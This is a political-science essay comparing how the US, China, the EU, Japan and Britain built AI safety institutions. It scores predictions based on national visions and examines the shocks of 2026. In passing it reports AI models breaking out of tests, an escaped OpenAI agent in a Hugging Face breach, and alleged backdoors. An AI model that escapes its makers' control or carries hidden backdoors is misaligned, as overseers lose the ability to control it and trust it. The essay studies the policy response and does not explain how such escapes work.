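Ordinary citizens probably have so little influence because most do not yet base their votes on AI. When an issue ranks low among the public's concerns, officials, companies and organized groups have more freedom to settle it among themselves. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, advanced education and professional jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than others did. If officials resemble that group, a government could believe its policy is moderate even though most citizens would have chosen more caution.

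## Do national visions predict safety institutions?

A country's vision of AI can be made to explain opposite outcomes after the fact. One could say that American officials want to win a race, so they test models for hacking ability but refuse to license them, and that Japanese officials want a helper for an ageing country, so they write guidelines. But if Japan had passed a strict law in 2025, people could have said that a country planning to live with machines naturally wants them to be safe. A test of whether visions predict institutions needs rules that prevent such after-the-fact explanations.

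### Rules for a fair test

Evidence for a national vision has to predate the institution that the vision is meant to explain. Otherwise the reasoning can become circular, which is the most common mistake. For example, someone might explain Japan's soft AI law by saying that Japanese people see AI as a partner, then cite the law as evidence that they see it that way. Nothing could prove this explanation wrong. The 2019 order that launched the American AI Initiative and China's 2017 development plan meet the condition. So do the European Union's strategy, ethics guidelines and white paper of 2018 to 2020, and Japan's Society 5.0 programme of 2016 and principles of 2019.

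Anyone who reads these documents now knows what happened next and will tend to notice the passages that fit, even if the documents were written beforehand. A prediction also has to be specific enough to be proved wrong, and terms like "human-centric" are too vague for that because they suit almost any policy.

Four countries is also a very small sample. If a judge had to match descriptions of the four visions to descriptions of the four sets of institutions, with the countries' names removed, there would be 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible pairings. A judge who guessed would get all four right about 4 percent of the time and at least two right about 29 percent of the time. Even a perfect score would show only that visions and institutions are correlated. The countries also differ in legal tradition, industry and party system, and a judge given descriptions of their legal traditions instead could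 probably match those to the institutions just as well.

Following one country over time is more informative, because most of these differences stay fixed while policy changes. Shocks that reach every country at about the same time are also useful, because only the reactions differ.

### Sixteen predictions

The table covers four questions for each country: which dangers get the most attention, whether a lasting institution works on loss of control, what kind of body leads, and how much legal force the rules have. Each prediction is what a careful reader could have expected from the earlier documents. A prediction counts as too vague if those documents were consistent with quite different outcomes.

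| Country | Question | Prediction | Late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Main dangers | Foreign rivals, theft of technology | Cyberattacks, foreign models, theft | Hit |
| United States | Loss of control | No lasting home | State laws, a voluntary federal commitment | Miss |
| United States | Lead body | A standards agency or a security agency | NSA, with CAISI | Too vague |
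| United States | Legal force | No compulsory licences | Voluntary testing | Hit |
| China | Main dangers | Threats to public order | Forbidden content, fakes | Hit |
| China | Loss of control | Some safety work that does not slow industry | Detailed guidance, voluntary tests | Too vague |
| China | Lead body | A ministry that promotes science or industry | The internet regulator | Miss |
| China | Legal force | Strict on public order, light elsewhere | Strict on content, light elsewhere | Hit |
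| European Union | Main dangers | Violations of rights, unsafe products | Both, though with key rules delayed | Hit |
| European Union | Loss of control | No lasting home | A binding duty with fines | Miss |
| European Union | Lead body | Some regulator for the single market | The AI Office and national authorities | Too vague |
| European Union | Legal force | Binding law | Binding law | Hit |
| Japan | Main dangers | Privacy, security, unfairness, dependence and others | Copyright, dependence, cyberattacks and others | Too vague |
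| Japan | Loss of control | Advice on off switches, or nothing | Guidance, with a duty proposed | Too vague |
| Japan | Lead body | A coordinator that promotes AI | A headquarters under the prime minister | Hit |
| Japan | Legal force | Soft law | No fines yet, penalties proposed | Hit for now |

Eight of the 16 predictions were hits, three were misses and five were too vague to score. A stricter judge might not give the European Union a hit on main dangers, because it postponed its rules on hiring software. A more generous judge might give China a hit on loss of control.

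Changing a few scores would not alter the pattern much. All four predictions about legal force were correct, at least for now, but none of those about loss of control were. Someone reading the American and European documents would have expected nothing on loss of control, and the Chinese and Japanese documents gave little guidance either way.

The four correct predictions about legal force are less impressive because we could have made them without national visions, by expecting each government to treat AI as it had already treated other technologies. American standards officials had written voluntary guidance for software, Chinese regulators had censored online publishers, European lawmakers had set requirements for products, and Japanese ministries had asked companies to cooperate. These habits would also have led us to expect the Chinese internet regulator to be the lead body, which the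 2017 plan gave little reason to predict. But like the visions, they would not have predicted the rise of loss of control as a concern.

### The Mythos shock

In March 2026, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* argued that rapid progress toward global rules might become politically feasible only in a crisis. A milder event followed the next month, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organizations, to help them secure their own systems. Governments with four different visions of AI all had to decide how to respond to the same model.

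| Country | First major measure afterwards | Delay | Who led it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Executive order of June 2 | About 2 months | Treasury, NSA, CISA | Voluntary, classified tests before release |
| Japan | Second Basic Plan, July | About 3 months | Cabinet Office | Evaluation of frontier models by the safety institute |
| European Union | Information requests of August 24 | Over 4 months | AI Office | Questions under existing law, with fines possible |
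| China | Safety framework, September | About 5 months | Standards committee, under the internet regulator | Guidance |

The European Union had fixed its August enforcement date in the 2024 Act, and the Chinese committee publishes a framework every September, so both would probably have acted then even without Mythos. Only the American and Japanese governments clearly changed course because of new models.

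Access seems to explain their speed at least as well as vision does. Anthropic is an American company and had an agreement to cooperate with Japan's safety institute. The company restricts access to its models in China (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026), so Chinese officials mostly had to judge Mythos from outside.

Officials in all four places treated Mythos mainly as a cybersecurity problem. Responses were also similar after the year's second shock, when models from several companies broke out of tests. Google's Gemini was among them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. Within four months, concern about AI that acts outside its makers' control had appeared in the American companies' promises to Trump, China's framework, the European Commission's announcements and Japan's outline for a bill.

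The responses differed much more in form than in subject. American officials accepted promises, Chinese officials issued guidance, the Commission asked questions it could back with fines, and Japanese officials proposed orders backed by penalties. National visions therefore predicted the form of the response better than its subject. Someone who knew what the new models could do could have guessed the subject in every country, even without having heard of Society 5.0 or the American AI Initiative.

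Even the form an institution took often had more local causes than a national vision. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a contest among American agencies. CAISI had the most experience of testing frontier models, but in April the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because of Burns's earlier work at Anthropic. The White House's cyber office sought to lead the work and helped draft the June order. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency had run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024. A vision of AI as a race is consistent with choosing any of these agencies, so it cannot explain why the NSA came out ahead.

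### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two governments with the most reason to compete, also agreed to talk about AI safety. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced an official dialogue on AI. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House made no formal announcement at first, but Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, more or less confirmed the dialogue in interviews. Bessent cited the "step function jump" that came with the Mythos model and wanted to keep such models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Trump said he wanted some guardrails but that they were hard to set up while the two countries were competing.

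Some Chinese experts wanted a wider agenda. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a round-up of their views, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks cited Mythos and warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial trouble. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two countries to exchange incident reports and testing methods, but said China would not accept rules set by the United States alone.

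Bessent had expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to happen. On September 3, Xiao complained in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that Beijing still had not published an agenda, leaving the Americans to shape most of it. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials discussed AI in New York on September 20, during trade consultations led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng.

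A summit in Washington followed within days. The US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for alerting each other to incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant an alert.

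The official American and Chinese texts are almost identical except for one term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council on an "AI Dialogue". Trump disliked the term "AI" and had chosen "super intelligence" as a new name for the whole technology, so the American text shows no more concern than the Chinese one about machines that surpass people.

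On November 10, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

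Bessent then said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's general call for human control but no military agreement. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The reported agreement resembles a November 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

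The talks are mixed evidence for the theory. Trump's vision of AI as a race helps explain why he resisted guardrails that might slow American companies. But he still agreed to an incident channel with the main rival, and the two governments found common ground on human control, which their founding AI documents hardly discussed.

The choice of ministries is harder to explain with this theory. In 2024, the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. In 2026, the work went to the Treasury and a vice-premier responsible for trade talks. Asia Society explains that the dialogue grew out of trade negotiations that Trump had already put Bessent in charge of, although the Treasury has little history in AI policy and Bessent has a small staff. Neither country's vision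 of AI had changed in a way that would explain the move.

### Companies, ministries and rival states

The location of the AI industry seems to predict who will resist a rule better than it predicts which danger the rule will address. Governments may protect the AI companies they have, as the French and German governments did in 2023. But that does not easily explain why California passed a law on catastrophic risk when most of the leading American developers are based there, or why China has content rules that mainly burden Chinese companies.

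Legal powers and the division of work between ministries explain more of the details. Asia Society calls the central problem an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the officials who know how to test frontier models are usually not the ones with the authority to restrict them. CAISI can evaluate a model but not block it. Several Chinese agencies have a stake in AI, but none clearly has both the knowledge and the power to judge frontier models. Xiao uses the same phrase for a wider gap between the companies and universities that have most of the expertise and the governments that would have to manage a crisis.

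The European Union has narrowed this gap more than the others, because the Commission already enforced rules across the single market and could add AI specialists to an office with legal powers. The structure of ministries explains why the American and European responses looked different. But ministries change slowly, so their structure doesn't explain why both governments became more concerned about autonomous models in the same summer.

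Rivalry between states is difficult to separate from the American vision, which is largely about rivalry. Countries that talk about a race but have less at stake in beating China can help separate the two. German officials talked this way in 2018, and Germany later accepted a binding European law, so racing language does not always lead to a refusal to regulate. Actual competition between the two leading AI powers may matter more, since Trump has argued that regulation would let China overtake the United States, and Beijing rejected Amodei's proposal for a slowdown.

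But rivalry cannot explain everything the American and Chinese governments did in 2026. Xiao describes growing agreement on the importance of AI safety alongside growing distrust, including threats of American sanctions on Chinese AI companies and Chinese warnings about a backdoor in Claude. The two can coexist, as in the Hugging Face breach, when an open Chinese model from Z.ai helped contain the escaped OpenAI agent, according to Xiao. Rivalry seems to limit how far either government will go, particularly on anything that might slow its own companies, while leaving considerable room for tests and guidance.

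### Parties, experts and imitation

A change of government best explains the rise and fall of American policy on algorithmic discrimination, but it works less well as an explanation elsewhere. The Communist Party governed China throughout the period when discussion of loss of control grew from a closing remark to a detailed list of incidents. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party led both the government that passed a law without fines in 2025 and the one that proposed penalties a year later.

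Experts and their funders had more influence on what the rules covered. Some of the same people were involved in several countries. Jaan Tallinn sat on the European Union's expert group on AI ethics and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which pressed the EU to cover general-purpose models. Yoshua Bengio helped write the European code of practice and worked with Andrew Yao in the dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists. In the United States, Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was helping to pay for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies.

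Donors worried about AI safety were especially active in Washington, but their money and access were not enough to produce a federal law. Industry donors spent heavily on the other side. In Brussels, experts failed to keep superintelligence in the 2019 guidelines, but those who wanted loss of control in the 2025 code succeeded. The later group probably had better evidence, because ChatGPT had persuaded many people that very capable models were no longer science fiction.

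Governments also copied each other. In November 2023, Britain hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, Japan and more than 20 other countries signed the resulting Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The declaration also mentions the problem of keeping such models in line with human intentions, but it created no legal duties.

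Four governments with different visions signed the same description of the danger before any of them had much of an institution to deal with it. The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, which Bengio chaired. The Chinese think tank that discussed Mythos in May 2026 cited this report, and Xiao took a list of risks from it for the talks with Washington. Officials and experts could use these texts whatever their country's vision was.

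AI safety institutes spread quickly. Britain and the United States announced theirs within days of each other, and Japan followed three months later. In November 2024 an international network of institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco. Its ten members included the European Union, Kenya and Singapore, but not China. National visions cannot easily explain why countries with such different industries and politics wanted the same kind of body at the same time, but imitation or the wish for a seat at international meetings can.

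Imitation explains the institutes' names and timing much better than their work. Japan's institute writes guides for companies, China's represents the country abroad, and the American one now looks for weaknesses in Chinese models. Each country may have adapted the idea it copied to its own vision, but each institute also resembles the organizations around it, such as the standards agency that houses the American one. Changes in vocabulary also spread by imitation. Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name in February 2025, the United States dropped "safety" four months later, and in December the network removed the word from its own name.

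### Britain as a control

Britain and the United States share a language and many films, and their publics are about equally likely to see AI as a possible existential threat. The two countries built similar safety institutions at first, but by 2026 the differences were large. This suggests that popular stories and public fears do not determine which institutions a country builds.

The British institute began as a taskforce with £100 million. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, had recently published an essay calling for companies to slow the race towards "God-like AI". Japan estimates that the institute now has more than three times as many people as CAISI. The Labour Party kept the institute when it took power in July 2024. Both institutes depend on agreements with companies and neither can stop a release, so they differ mainly in resources, stability and purpose.

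At first sight, earlier policy documents give a little support to the theory that national visions predict safety institutions. In its 2021 national AI strategy, two years before it set up the AI Safety Institute, the British government said it took seriously the long-term risk of a general AI whose goals do not match people's. The American executive order on AI of 2019 contains nothing comparable. A reader of both might have expected Britain to take the lead on loss of control.

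But that sentence was a small part of a strategy devoted mostly to making Britain an "AI superpower", which sounds much like the American vision of leadership. In March 2023 the same Conservative government published a policy paper that proposed no new AI law and no new regulator. Eight months later it hosted a summit on catastrophic risk and founded an institute. The official vision of AI had not changed much, but ministers had met the heads of the leading AI companies, ChatGPT had become famous, and well-known scientists had begun to warn about extinction. Some of the relevant expertise was also nearby, because Google DeepMind is based in London.

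Britain's position between larger powers may best explain its foreign policy. A country that cannot win a race against the United States and China can still gain influence by bringing them together. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on the subject in 2027. The government appears to want international principles before a British AI bill, so Britain may ask other countries to accept a principle that is not yet in its own law.

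Britain is an imperfect control because it is much smaller than the United States, its governments usually control Parliament, and its companies would bear less of the cost of strict rules on frontier AI. Still, the comparison makes explanations based on American films or English-speaking culture hard to defend.

### What counts as a safety matter

The best defense of the theory is that this test starts too late. It treats interests and shocks as facts that officials react to, but someone first has to decide that an event is a matter of AI safety, and national visions may influence that decision. China's safety framework lists foreign export controls on chips among the risks, and the American government told testers to look for Communist Party talking points in Chinese models. An engineer who wanted only to know whether a model was dangerous might not have thought of either.

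The same could be true of interests. Japan's second Basic Plan addresses the likenesses, voices and work of performers and artists near the start of its discussion of risk. In Washington, federal officials came to treat the theft of an AI company's model as a national security problem, but after January 2025 they mostly turned their attention away from people rejected by biased hiring programs. The programs were no less harmful under the new president, but officials stopped counting that harm as part of the same problem.

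This reply is partly convincing, especially for harms that people argue about. But political parties and organized groups can also decide which harms count, as the change of party in Washington shows. The reply is even less convincing for the two shocks of 2026, because officials in all four places recognized Mythos and the escaped models as safety matters. If visions affect which harms officials recognize, they didn't keep officials in any of the four places from recognizing these.

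The argument could also become circular again if researchers infer a country's vision from the events its officials took seriously, because the vision will then always appear to explain the officials' choices. A fairer test would start from a list of incidents compiled outside government, such as the public AI Incident Database. Researchers could rate each incident's severity without knowing how governments responded, and use only documents that predate the incidents to predict which governments would act. If equally serious incidents led to new rules mainly where those documents had treated that kind of harm as important, and if party, industry and existing agencies could not explain the pattern, the theory would have much better support than it has from sixteen predictions made with hindsight.
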